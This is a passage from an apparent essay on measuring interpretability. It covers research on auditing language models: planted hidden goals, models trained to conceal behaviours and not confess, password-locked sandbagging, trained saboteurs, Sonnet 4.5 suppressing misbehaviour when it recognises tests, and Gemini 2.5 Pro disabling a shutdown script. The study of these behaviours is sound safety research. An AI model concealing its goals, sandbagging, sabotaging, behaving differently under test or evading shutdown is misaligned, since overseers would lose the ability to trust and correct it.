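$$\text{rate} = \frac{I(\text{human answers};\ \text{model outputs})}{t}$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, in bits, and $t$ is the average response time. Suppose a model answers yes and no equally often, and people's mistakes are equally common in both directions. If people given one explanation match 90% of the model's answers, taking five seconds each, their answers carry 0.53 bits, or 0.11 bits per second. If they match only 80% with a second explanation but take two seconds, their answers carry 0.28 bits, or 0.14 per second. The second explanation gets the better score although people make twice as many mistakes with it. That may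 be the right trade-off for workers who label thousands of reviews, as in the experiments, but not for an auditor who has a week to look for a hidden fault. We would also expect quick answers from people who feel that they understand and don't stop to check.

Schmidt and Biessmann also propose a measure of excessive trust, which divides this rate by the same rate for the true answers. A result above 1 means that people's answers match the model's more closely than they match the true ones. In the first case above, if people matched 80% of the true answers, the result would be 0.53 divided by 0.28, or about 1.9. Response time cancels out if both rates come from the same answers, so the measure depends only on agreement. Unlike a rating of trust, it would detect people who follow a model's mistakes without realising it.

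### Which measure to use

To compare how well people understand two networks, researchers should measure how well they predict each network's behavior, because predictions can be checked against a right answer. The evidence above suggests that these studies should include a control group without explanations and a baseline explanation that reveals only labels, and should report ordinary cases, unusual cases and the network's errors separately. If the claim is about a mechanism, the questions should cover activations or the effects of changing the network. If people need to catch errors, researchers should measure that directly, since the apartment experiments show that error detection can get worse as prediction gets better.

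Defenders of the scalar view can fairly exclude ratings from the measure. As in the earlier comparison with temperature, researchers may drop a measure that disagrees with the rest only if they have a separate reason to distrust it. They have one here, because misleading explanations can raise trust and people feel that they understand zippers until they try to explain them. But excluding ratings removes only one source of disagreement, and different tests of performance may still rank networks differently.

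Ratings are the right measure when the question is about the feeling of understanding itself. A company may want to know whether doctors will read and trust a tool's explanations, because the tool won't help if they don't. The feeling also influences when people stop looking. An auditor who feels sure after finding one clear circuit may not search for a second. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of relying on interpretability for safety.

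To measure that risk, researchers need both numbers from the same people. Instead of a rating from 1 to 5, they could ask for the probability that each prediction is right, and score it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Someone who says 90% every time but is right only 60% of the time scores

$$0.6 \times (0.9-1)^2 + 0.4 \times (0.9-0)^2 = 0.33$$

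where lower is better. Someone equally accurate who says 60% every time scores 0.24. Predictive success alone would treat these two people as equals, but the first is more likely to approve a network that they have misunderstood.

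## Should we measure whether specific safety questions can be answered, or how much of the network is understood?

People who want to use interpretability for safety have proposed two targets for tests of prediction. One is answerability, which is how reliably people can answer a stated question about a network when they have access to its internals. Typical questions are whether a model pursues a hidden goal and whether it detects that it is being tested. The other target is global understanding, an account of everything the network computes. People can answer a specific question without global understanding. For example, researchers detected the trigger in Hubinger's model without being able to explain most of the network.

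### A score for each question

People can answer some questions just by talking to a model, so a fair score counts only what access to the internals adds:

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{behaviour and internals}) - P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{behaviour alone})$$

Suppose auditors examine 100 versions of a model, half of which have a hidden goal. They classify 60 correctly when they can only chat with the models and 85 when they can also inspect activations, a gain of 25 percentage points. A small gain can mean either that the internals are hard to interpret or that auditors could already classify most of the models from their behaviour, so researchers should report both accuracies and the difference.

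The exact question matters too. Capable models may recognise a safety test and suppress misbehaviour, so *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes training probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell from a model's activations whether it is in a test or in real use. It treats accuracy that stays above chance as evidence that the model has this information. But test prompts usually differ from real ones in their wording, and a probe may detect only that difference. A classifier trained on the prompts alone would be a useful baseline. If it is right 90% of the time and the probe 92%, the activations have added little. Even a large gain would show only that the information is present. To find out whether it affects the model's behaviour, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

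With several questions, each network gets a profile instead of a single score. The gains in this table are invented.

| Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it pursue a hidden goal? | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Does it register that someone is testing it? | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Does it hide what it can do? | 10 | 5 | 10 |

As in the earlier matrix of tasks, A does at least as well as B on every question, so it ranks above B whatever the weights. C's place relative to either of them depends on the weights. Mathematicians call this a partial order. Adding a question to the list can increase, but never reduce, the number of pairs whose order depends on the weights.

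We can therefore test the scalar view with a long list of questions. If the gains on different questions were unrelated and there were no ties, the same one of two networks would lead on all $k$ questions with probability $2^{1-k}$, which is 25% for three questions and 0.2% for ten. If every gain reflected one underlying quantity, the same network would lead on every question, apart from measurement error.

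### What auditing games have found

Researchers can check an answer about a hidden goal only if they already know whether the model has one, so they plant the goal themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a problem, and another team investigates without knowing what the problem is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, which are automated scorers used in training, and to conceal that this was its objective. Three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. Four teams are too few to reliably compare the different techniques they used, and people can't repeat a game once they know the answer.

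In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were both key to winning, so these results don't isolate what the model's internals contributed. An outside auditor may not have the training data. The agent's success rate may also be unrepresentative, because the researchers developed it on the same game.

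In *AuditBench*, a larger test, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour by training some copies on conversations that showed it and others on documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in all. Before this step, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations confessed in response to about 9%. The stronger method, which penalised confessions as well as rewarding evasive answers, reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

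An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. The agent could always use ordinary chat, and the table shows its results when it also had one other tool.

| Added tool | Uses internals? | Success rate | Change from chat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% | – |
| Continuing raw text, many prompts | No | 58.0% | +22.5 |
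| Writing the user's messages, many prompts | No | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Continuing a reply the agent has started, many prompts | No | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% | −13.2 |

In the three best tools, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts and passed all the results to the agent. Without that help, the same three techniques did no better than chat.

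The five tools that used internals clearly helped with only one of four equally large groups of models. They raised average success by 6.7 points on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession. On models trained on conversations with the same weaker training, they changed it by less than a point. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 points for documents and 3.8 for conversations. The average gain over all 56 models is about zero, so reporting only that average would hide the improvement in the first group.

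The measured gain from interpretability tools also depends on which behavioural test they are compared with. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In the models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat, and in 8 of 16 when it could see the features of a sparse autoencoder. It found it in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The oracle's gain over chat is 81 percentage points. But the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with the best tools that use no internals, so the oracle's gain over those is −6 points. A developer could therefore make a network look far more interpretable by comparing interpretability tools with a weak behavioural test instead of a strong one.

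The agent lost accuracy from having extra tools, whereas an ideal investigator would not, since it could ignore their results. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued those false leads. On a model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. These scores therefore depend on the investigator as well as the network, as the relational view would predict. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that stronger agents may need less help to use the techniques well.

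The tools ranked differently for different behaviours. The agent found the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's conversations and in 17 with chat alone. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 of 64 runs with Petri and in 60 with chat.

The models themselves were easier to rank. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, across behaviours and tools, models trained on documents were consistently easier to audit and models with the stronger training were consistently harder. This partly supports a single scale of how easy a model is to audit. But most of the tools used no internals, and all the models are versions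 of one network that differ mainly in how hard someone worked to hide something in them. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about whether two independently trained networks would keep the same order from question to question.

### Finding nothing when there is nothing to find

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so an investigator who always lists ten suspicions is not penalised for the false ones. Someone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how often an audit raises a false alarm. For this reason, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included harmless models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging is hiding one's abilities in a test. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners trained five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not underperform but had odd habits that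 could mislead an auditor.

A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to classify the models, using transcripts, prompts and probes for deception. They got one right, missing one of the two sandbaggers and flagging all three harmless models. In a second phase, with 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, one fewer than if they had called every model harmless.

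Probes did better than methods based on behaviour. They indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tasks, but the harmless models' quirks also triggered them, and the blue team struggled to decide which results to trust. The game had only five models and one blue team, so it can't provide an error rate. It shows that a probe can carry real information about a question without letting people answer it reliably.

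Training the models was more useful. After training on a single correct demonstration of a test question, every sandbagger performed at its full level. Some harmless models also improved, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But some safety decisions depend only on how dangerous a model's abilities are. That question is easier, because a developer could train the model this way and measure its abilities without finding out whether it had been sandbagging.

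### The case for specific questions

Neel Nanda's team set out the main argument for this approach in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. After years of trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, the team was disappointed with the progress. It now chooses a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then a proxy task, which is a test on today's models that tracks progress toward the goal. One such task is finding an objective planted in a model. Google DeepMind regards this as a test of understanding because researchers have to work out what is going on inside the model.

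Its leading example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of the existing safety tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with recognising tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. This was enough to show that the 0% was misleading, even though their understanding of the network was very incomplete and the direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The finding answers one question and doesn't measure how interpretable Sonnet 4.5 is overall.

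The 8% estimate is less certain than the conclusion that 0% was wrong. Changing activations can have side effects, and Google DeepMind says a core difficulty is verifying that a change in behaviour comes from suppressing the model's recognition of tests. The estimate also depends on which direction the researchers subtract, because several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave.

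Scores for global understanding are also hard to use. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately a few features could reconstruct a network's activations. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but they couldn't say what anyone could do with an error that was smaller but not zero. They learned more from testing the autoencoders on tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false.

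Overall scores can also hide the answer to a specific question. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) audited five models using only their behaviour. They had trained three of the models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to conceal it. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations, and its average scores clearly singled out only one saboteur. A human who read the most suspicious conversations identified all five models correctly in under two hours. A few suspicious conversations barely change an average, so if 20 of 2,000 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 1, the average is only 1.09.

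Finally, global understanding may not be achievable. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. A terabyte of text is roughly 170 billion words, which would take someone about 1,270 years of nonstop reading. An explanation a thousand times shorter would still take 15 months. People might still consult a long explanation like an encyclopedia, reading only the parts they need, but they would then be answering particular questions.

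### The case for understanding the whole network

Any list of safety questions will be incomplete, because an auditor can't anticipate every way a large language model might be dangerous. A network could do well on every listed question and still have an unexplained part that matters more than all of them. Developers might also train their models until the listed questions have reassuring answers. Google DeepMind acknowledges this danger and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly state that they should lie. Such a detector would score well on a benchmark but miss a careful deceiver.

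Leo Gao argues for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares testing one hypothesis at a time to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each printout gives a little information and may mislead. A programmer who uses a debugger often notices several false assumptions at once, including some they didn't know they were making. Gao also thinks that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will fail, which matters because future systems may be very different from today's.

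An explanation of most of a network can still miss rare behaviour. An explanation that is right on 99% of inputs can be wrong on 100 in every 10,000, so it can completely miss a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 inputs. If the model handles a million requests a day, that behaviour will appear about 100 times a day. In general, an explanation that covers a share $c$ of inputs can miss any behaviour whose frequency is no more than $1-c$. To be sure of including the once-in-10,000 behaviour, it would have to cover more than 99.99% of inputs.

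Scores based on average performance are even less sensitive to rare behaviour. To compute one, researchers replace part of a network with what the explanation predicts and measure how much of its performance the network keeps. If the network's average error is 3.0 and rises to 8.0 when the part is deleted, an explanation that brings it back to 3.05 recovers 4.95 of the 5 points, or 99%. Another explanation is perfect except on one input in 10,000, where the error is 10 points higher. That raises the average by only 0.001, so the second explanation recovers 99.98%. It scores higher even though it is wrong about the inputs that an auditor would most want to know about.

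Testing behaviour has a similar weakness. A tester who tries 10,000 random inputs has a 37% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs on average once in 10,000 inputs, and one who draws from the wrong inputs, such as only prompts dated 2023, may never see it. An incomplete explanation has one advantage over both tests and lists of questions, because an operator can compare it with the network while the network is in use, and stop to investigate whenever the two disagree. This works only if the comparison takes little compute and disagreements are rare. With a million requests a day, an explanation with 99% coverage could raise 10,000 alarms a day.

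The choice between the two targets matters most for claims that a network never does something. One clear finding can establish that a model has a hidden goal, but establishing that it has none requires ruling out every place where one could be. A commenter on Gao's post uses this point to argue against him that answering even one question perfectly would require accounting for all of the network's detail, to show that no hidden structure invalidates the answer. The commenter thinks this is impossible, and also doubts that an ambitious programme that settled for good but imperfect answers would differ much from a pragmatic one.

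To show that only one unit in the small credit network from earlier depends on the district, an analyst has to check the other unit too, which takes a minute. In a network with billions of weights, the same claim involves all of them. Perfectly answering a question about what a network never does therefore requires something close to understanding the whole network, but a question that one discovery can settle requires far less. AuditBench tests only the second kind of question, since all its models have something to find. A high score there is good evidence that auditors can find behaviours like those in the benchmark, but much weaker evidence that a network has no problems when auditors find none.

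Another commenter asks whether researchers might explain a network separately on many small sets of inputs, which together cover all inputs, and still have no single explanation of the whole network. These separate explanations would be enough to support a claim about all inputs, if the sets did cover them all. Global understanding would also then depend on how researchers divide the inputs, just as scores for features depend on how they divide the network.

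Global understanding is also hard to use for comparing networks. Gao reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise. He sees this as room for progress, but a measure can't rank networks if they all score zero. Researchers have to use weaker measures, such as whether a circuit is enough to reproduce one chosen behaviour. Gao's group trained new models with very few connections and explained simple behaviours with about half a dozen units and attention channels, whereas a well-known circuit from 2022 used more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each. He notes that randomly chosen units in the new models are much harder to understand than those in the circuits, so this progress is limited to selected behaviours and doesn't yet provide a score for a whole network.

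A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that demanding practical goals steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. This is a reason to let some researchers follow their curiosity, but once the discoveries are made, we can still score networks by which safety questions can be answered.

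For now, it is better to compare networks by which safety questions researchers can answer than by how much of each network they understand, because they can check the answers and decisions usually depend on them. But researchers should choose the questions before they see the results, publish the results for every question, and not present good results as evidence that a network has no hidden problems.

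### Do planted behaviours stand in for natural ones?

Answerability scores depend on planted behaviours, which may be easier or harder to find than behaviours that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow training, the kind used to plant behaviours, changes a small and readable part of a network's representations. A problem that developed gradually during ordinary training could be much more spread out. But Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that came to sandbag on its own might write out its strategy where auditors could read it.

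AuditBench gives the clearest evidence that the method of planting matters. Every group of models had the same 14 behaviours, but the agent's success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the researchers had trained the models, and tools that used internals helped in one group and hurt in others. Since the results depend on how a behaviour was planted, we should be cautious about treating planted behaviours as substitutes for natural ones. The absolute success rates are probably the results least likely to transfer.

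How easily a saboteur can be detected also depends on how the models it is compared with misbehave. Treutlein and colleagues' harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, in a scattered and erratic way, so the average scores hid two of the three saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated auditor would have caught all three on its own if the comparison had been with the released version of Sonnet 4.5.

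Auditing tools sometimes find behaviours that nobody planted. Anthropic reports that one of its agents noticed copies of Claude Opus 4 tend to drift into expressions of spiritual bliss in long conversations with each other. Such findings show that the tools can succeed, but to calculate how often they do, researchers would also have to know about the natural behaviours the tools missed.

A better check would use behaviours that nobody planted and that researchers have since established by other means, such as Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests. Auditors who didn't know the answer could apply the same tools to these models, to see whether tools and networks rank in the same order as they do with planted behaviours. Suitable cases are hard to find because behaviour that looks alarming can have a harmless explanation. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that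 would have shut it down. From the model's written reasoning, they concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt said that shutdown did, the model always complied, so an auditor who reported a hidden drive for self-preservation would have been wrong.

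## What does a trend line across model sizes require, and can experiments with people supply it?

To say whether networks become harder or easier to understand as they grow, researchers need a trend line, meaning a curve of one interpretability score against model size, training compute or capability. The points on such a line are comparable only if little besides the network changes between them:

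- The task has to be the same at every size, with items of the same difficulty.
- The scores need a common zero, which is what people would achieve if the explanation taught them nothing.
- Researchers have to divide every network into parts by the same recipe.
- They have to sample those parts by the same rule, and not take the clearest layers of one network and random layers of another.
- The readers need the same background, tools and time, and have to try equally hard.
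- Scores have to stay well below the maximum, because nobody can improve on a perfect score.

Human-grounded experiments, in which people do a simplified task, have the best chance of meeting these requirements, because the experimenter controls nearly everything.

### Nine image networks and a forced choice

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel looked for an effect of scale on interpretability in nine image networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters (adjustable values). They thought scale might help because a network with more units has less need to store several concepts in one unit, and because earlier work had found that networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

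In each trial, participants saw nine photographs that activate a single unit very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chose the one they thought activates the unit strongly. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant, and the researchers found no effect of network size or of training-set size, which ranged from one million to 400 million images. In a second version of the test, artificial images replaced the 18 example photographs. People did worse with these for every network tested, and their scores may have been lower for networks that were better at classifying photographs.

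The experiment could have missed a small effect. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel chose the number of units to detect a difference of ten percentage points between two networks, which they regard as practically relevant. In their pilot, the scores of single units had a standard deviation of 15 points. With 84 units per network, the standard error is about 1.6 points for each network's average and about 2.3 points for the difference between two networks. A true difference of three or four points would therefore often go undetected.

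The sizes also cover only a 13-fold range. The largest vision model of the time had 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as the largest in the experiment, but its weights were not public. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel thought it unlikely that more models would change the results drastically, but this is an extrapolation. Most of their networks differ in design as well as size. The comparison that comes closest to isolating size is between ResNet-50, a common image network, and a version of it with wider layers.

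The experiment meets some requirements better than others. The task was the same for every network, and the participants were all experienced workers from one crowdsourcing site who had to pass the same attention checks. But the researchers sampled units from different kinds of layers in different networks. For GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest network, they followed earlier work and used only the last layers of each main block, while for most others they also used layers inside the blocks. The web page for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* presents GoogLeNet as still the most interpretable of the nine networks, but the difference in sampling may explain some of its lead.

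The choice of layers can matter a lot. In the two networks trained on 400 million images, units in later layers were clearly easier to understand than units in earlier ones. The same designs trained on less data showed much weaker patterns. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel suggest that large training sets may make later layers clearer at the expense of earlier ones. If so, more data could appear to help or hurt interpretability depending on whether a study sampled only the last layers or only early ones.

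Scores also depend on how difficult the items are. An average of 80% is below the ceiling, but the two photographs participants chose between were the most extreme in a very large collection. When the researchers used less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, scores dropped sharply with photographs as examples and fell almost to chance with artificial images. Units that people understood well in the easy version were not always easy to understand in the harder ones. The researchers tested the harder versions only on ResNet-50 and a network of the same design trained on more data, so nobody knows whether larger networks would do better or worse on them.

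### A different zero for each network

The experiment also assumed that people who learned nothing from the examples would be right 50% of the time. Colin and colleagues tested this assumption in 2026 on two of the nine networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with more than three times as many parameters. They replaced the photographs that strongly activate a unit with photographs from the middle of its activation range, which give almost no information about what the unit responds to.

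People were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, both significantly above 50%. Colin and colleagues attribute this to elimination. If the weakly activating examples all show corn and one of the two new photographs does too, the other is probably the right answer, and a participant can choose it without knowing what the unit responds to. Participants in the 2023 experiment got feedback after every answer, so they could have discovered that this works.

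The published scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Which network comes out ahead depends on how we adjust them.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Points above 50% | 33 | 30 |
| Points above its own baseline | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Share of the possible gain over its baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% |

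Subtracting each baseline reverses the order, as Colin and colleagues point out. The last row comes from a different assumption. Suppose people know the answer from the strongly activating examples in a share $k$ of trials, and in the rest fall back on elimination, which is right with probability $b$. Their score is then

$$s = k + (1-k)\,b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

On this assumption, the two networks are nearly equal. We can't tell from the control experiment which adjustment is right, because it doesn't show how people combine elimination with understanding when they can use both.

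There are other reasons not to treat the new order as established. It combines baselines from 2026 with scores from 2023, so it depends on the two sets of participants having been equally good at elimination. Either lead could also easily be due to chance. If unit scores vary as much as they did in the pilot, ResNet-50's original 3-point lead has a standard error of about 2.3, and ViT-B/32's 3.4-point lead after subtraction has one of at least 2.7. The control does establish that the baselines differ, by 6.4 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 9 if we treat all answers as independent.

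This weakens the original finding of no trend but doesn't establish a trend. A flat line at 80% would mean that understanding doesn't change with size only if the baselines didn't change either. Larger networks could be somewhat easier to understand than the raw scores suggest if baselines generally fell as networks grew, or harder if baselines rose. Two networks of different designs aren't enough to establish which of these happened, if either did.

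The claim that the newest networks are less interpretable than older ones is weakened most, because it depends on differences of a few points. There is better support for the claim that no network is dramatically easier to understand, since the two rechecked networks still differ by only 3.4 points after subtraction, well short of the ten points that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel considered relevant. Baselines could hide a ten-point difference only if they varied more than they do between these two networks.

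The problem may also affect later work that relies on the 2023 data, such as the automated score in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), which was checked against human results.

### A better human-grounded experiment

In the localizability test that Colin and colleagues designed, people click on a photograph, so they can't answer by ruling out wrong options. The test also comes closer to a common zero, apart from the bias against local features described earlier. But five of the six networks they tested are about the same size. They chose them that way to keep size out of the comparison, and they say it remains open whether the gap between supervised and foundation models would persist in larger networks.

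Their results include one comparison across sizes, between the two supervised networks. The larger, ViT-B, scored higher than ViT-S on localizability and agreement, and the two were level on plausibility. Two sizes are too few for a trend line, and holding the recipe fixed is hard even for two. The researchers gave each autoencoder ten times as many features as the network's layer has units, which kept the ratio the same but made ViT-B's dictionary twice as large as ViT-S's. If larger dictionaries raise scores, as Heap and colleagues suspected, some of ViT-B's lead could come from its dictionary. A trend line would need to be measured both with dictionaries that grow with the network and with dictionaries of a fixed size.

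A convincing experiment seems affordable. Suppose researchers trained five sizes of one design on the same photographs, with each size the same multiple of the one before, and tested 84 units of each. If we number the sizes from −2 to 2, the squares of these numbers add up to 10. With a standard deviation of 15 points between units, the margin of error for the total change along a straight line from the smallest network to the largest would be about

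$$1.96 \times 4 \times \frac{15/\sqrt{84}}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 4 \text{ points}$$

Measuring a separate baseline for each size, about as precisely as Colin and colleagues did, would widen this uncertainty to about 5 points, which is precise enough to detect a ten-point change. The 2023 experiment cost about $12,000. This one would need fewer networks but a second group of participants for each network.

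Extra money would be better spent on more units than on more answers about each one. Colin and colleagues tested this by resampling a pilot study of 80 units. When they used all the answers about only 30 of the units, the average score varied by 1.4 points. When they kept all 80 units but used three answers about one image for each, it varied by 2.8 points.

The result would be a real trend line, but only for one task and one kind of person. It would show whether lay people find it easier to recognise what a typical part of a network responds to when the network is larger, but not whether an engineer could trace an error in it.

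### Real tasks change with the models

Application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do the real task, is arguably the most relevant kind. If auditors find fewer hidden problems in larger models, that matters regardless of how well people can describe single units. But most of the experiments of this kind described so far weren't designed to compare networks. The nutrition study, for example, used a simulated AI, so it had no network whose size could be varied.

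As models get more accurate, it becomes harder to keep a common zero and ceiling across model sizes. Suppose people accept a model's recommendations unless an explanation reveals an error, and explanations reveal a quarter of the errors. If a small model is right 80% of the time, explanations raise people's accuracy from 80% to 85%. If a large model is right 98% of the time, they raise it from 98% to 98.5%. A trend line based on gains in accuracy would wrongly show a steep fall in interpretability, because the gain shrinks from 5 points to half a point even though people catch the same share of errors.

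The tasks, users and tools also change from one generation of models to the next. Asking whether a model fakes solutions to programming problems makes little sense if the model can't program. Auditors improve with practice and better tools, so researchers have to test old and new models side by side. Suppose auditors find 40% of the planted problems in a model today. If other auditors two years later find 50% in a larger model but 55% in the old one, the larger model is harder to audit, even though the rate rose from 40% to 50%.

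Both comparisons are useful. The rise shows that auditing is keeping up with the models, which may be what a regulator most wants to know. Only the comparison of 55% with 50% gives information about the networks. A series that includes an old model in every round would provide both comparisons.

### What would make audits repeatable

A trend line across model sizes first needs a fixed set of questions that apply to small and large models alike, with answers that the organisers know and the auditors don't. If the organisers plant the problems, they also have to check that each is about equally strong at every size.

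The auditors have to be blind to the answers, and nobody can be blind twice. Sheshadri and colleagues give this as a reason for using AI agents instead of people. One way to get more out of each auditor is to rotate the questions:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | Question A | Question B | Question C |
| Auditor 2 | Question B | Question C | Question A |
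| Auditor 3 | Question C | Question A | Question B |

Each model size gets every auditor once and every question once, so a skilled auditor or an easy question helps all sizes equally. No auditor sees the same question twice. The organisers would also have to keep the answers secret between rounds. Publishing AuditBench's 14 behaviours helped other researchers, but anyone who has read the list can no longer audit those models blind.

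Finally, a separate group of auditors should work from behaviour alone at every size. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) explains why each size needs its own baseline. Larger models are better at nearly every task, so an improvement with size proves little by itself. The paper trains language models of four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, to describe their own activations, and at each size compares the results with how well the model can describe the same topics when asked directly. Auditors might likewise do better on a larger model just because it answers their questions more clearly.

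Meeting all these conditions with people would take many thousands of hours of work. The blue team in the sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues had 160 person-hours for five models, or 32 hours per model. To estimate a success rate to within ten percentage points, researchers need about 96 independent audits. At 32 hours each, those audits would take about 3,100 hours for one model size and 15,400 for five. Adding a behaviour-only group of the same size would double the total to about 31,000 hours, or 15 years of full-time work for one person. Shorter audits would reduce the total, but they might miss the problems that take longest to find.

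There seems to be no published series of experiments in which people audit models of increasing size under these conditions, although a company could have run one privately. Application-grounded evaluation therefore doesn't yet support a claim that interpretability rises or falls with model size.

The closest substitutes use machines as auditors. AuditBench, with its AI agent and chat-only baseline, already meets most of these conditions. It also planted the same 14 behaviours in a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B, and confirmed that the resulting models show the behaviours and rarely confess to them. But its main audit results cover only the 70-billion-parameter models. *WaXup* (2026) uses the 14-billion-parameter versions, but it measures how often models can be trained to describe their own hidden behaviour, so its results can't serve as the missing point. Even with the same test at both sizes,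 there would be only two points, from models made by different developers.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) asks one fixed question, whether a model's reply is a lie, about four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. It trains a small network to answer from the text of the reply alone, then with access to more and more of the model's internals. It sets the small network's size independently of the amount of input, which is a way to hold the auditor's effort fixed as models get wider. These features suit a trend line, but the four models come from different developers, so any difference between them could be due to training rather than size.

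If researchers save a copy of an AI agent or a small trained network, they can use it to repeat the same audit on every new model with no memory of the last one. That solves the problem of blinding, but the trend line would show how well one machine, rather than people, can audit models of different sizes. Researchers would still need to check at several sizes that people succeed on the same models as the machine does.

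## What do the published trends in automatic metrics show?

Automatic metrics avoid most of these costs, so functionally grounded evaluation has produced the clearest trends so far. In some of them, larger models score steadily better. But each study measures something different, from the number of connections in a circuit to the similarity of pictures, so a better score means something different in each.

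### Counting the connections in a circuit

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero. They did this because a computation should be easier for people to trace when each unit has few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

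To score a model, they wrote 20 simple tasks by hand. In each one, the model has to choose between two ways of continuing some code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A search program then looks for the smallest circuit that can do the task. It freezes every part outside the circuit at its average activation, so that those parts carry no information about the current input. The circuit has to reach an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Its edges are the non-zero weights that connect its parts. If $E_i$ is the number of edges for task $i$, the vertical axis is the geometric mean

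$$(E_1 E_2 \cdots E_{20})^{1/20}$$

and lower is better. Two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100, although their ordinary average is 505. Halving either circuit lowers the geometric mean to 71, so a model gets as much credit for simplifying a circuit that people could already follow as for simplifying one that they couldn't.

Gao and colleagues compared two ways of training and found that circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. To study the effect of size, they made the layers wider while keeping the number of layers the same. At a fixed width, making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. Wider models had a better trade-off between circuit size and loss, and increasing the width while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same reduced both.

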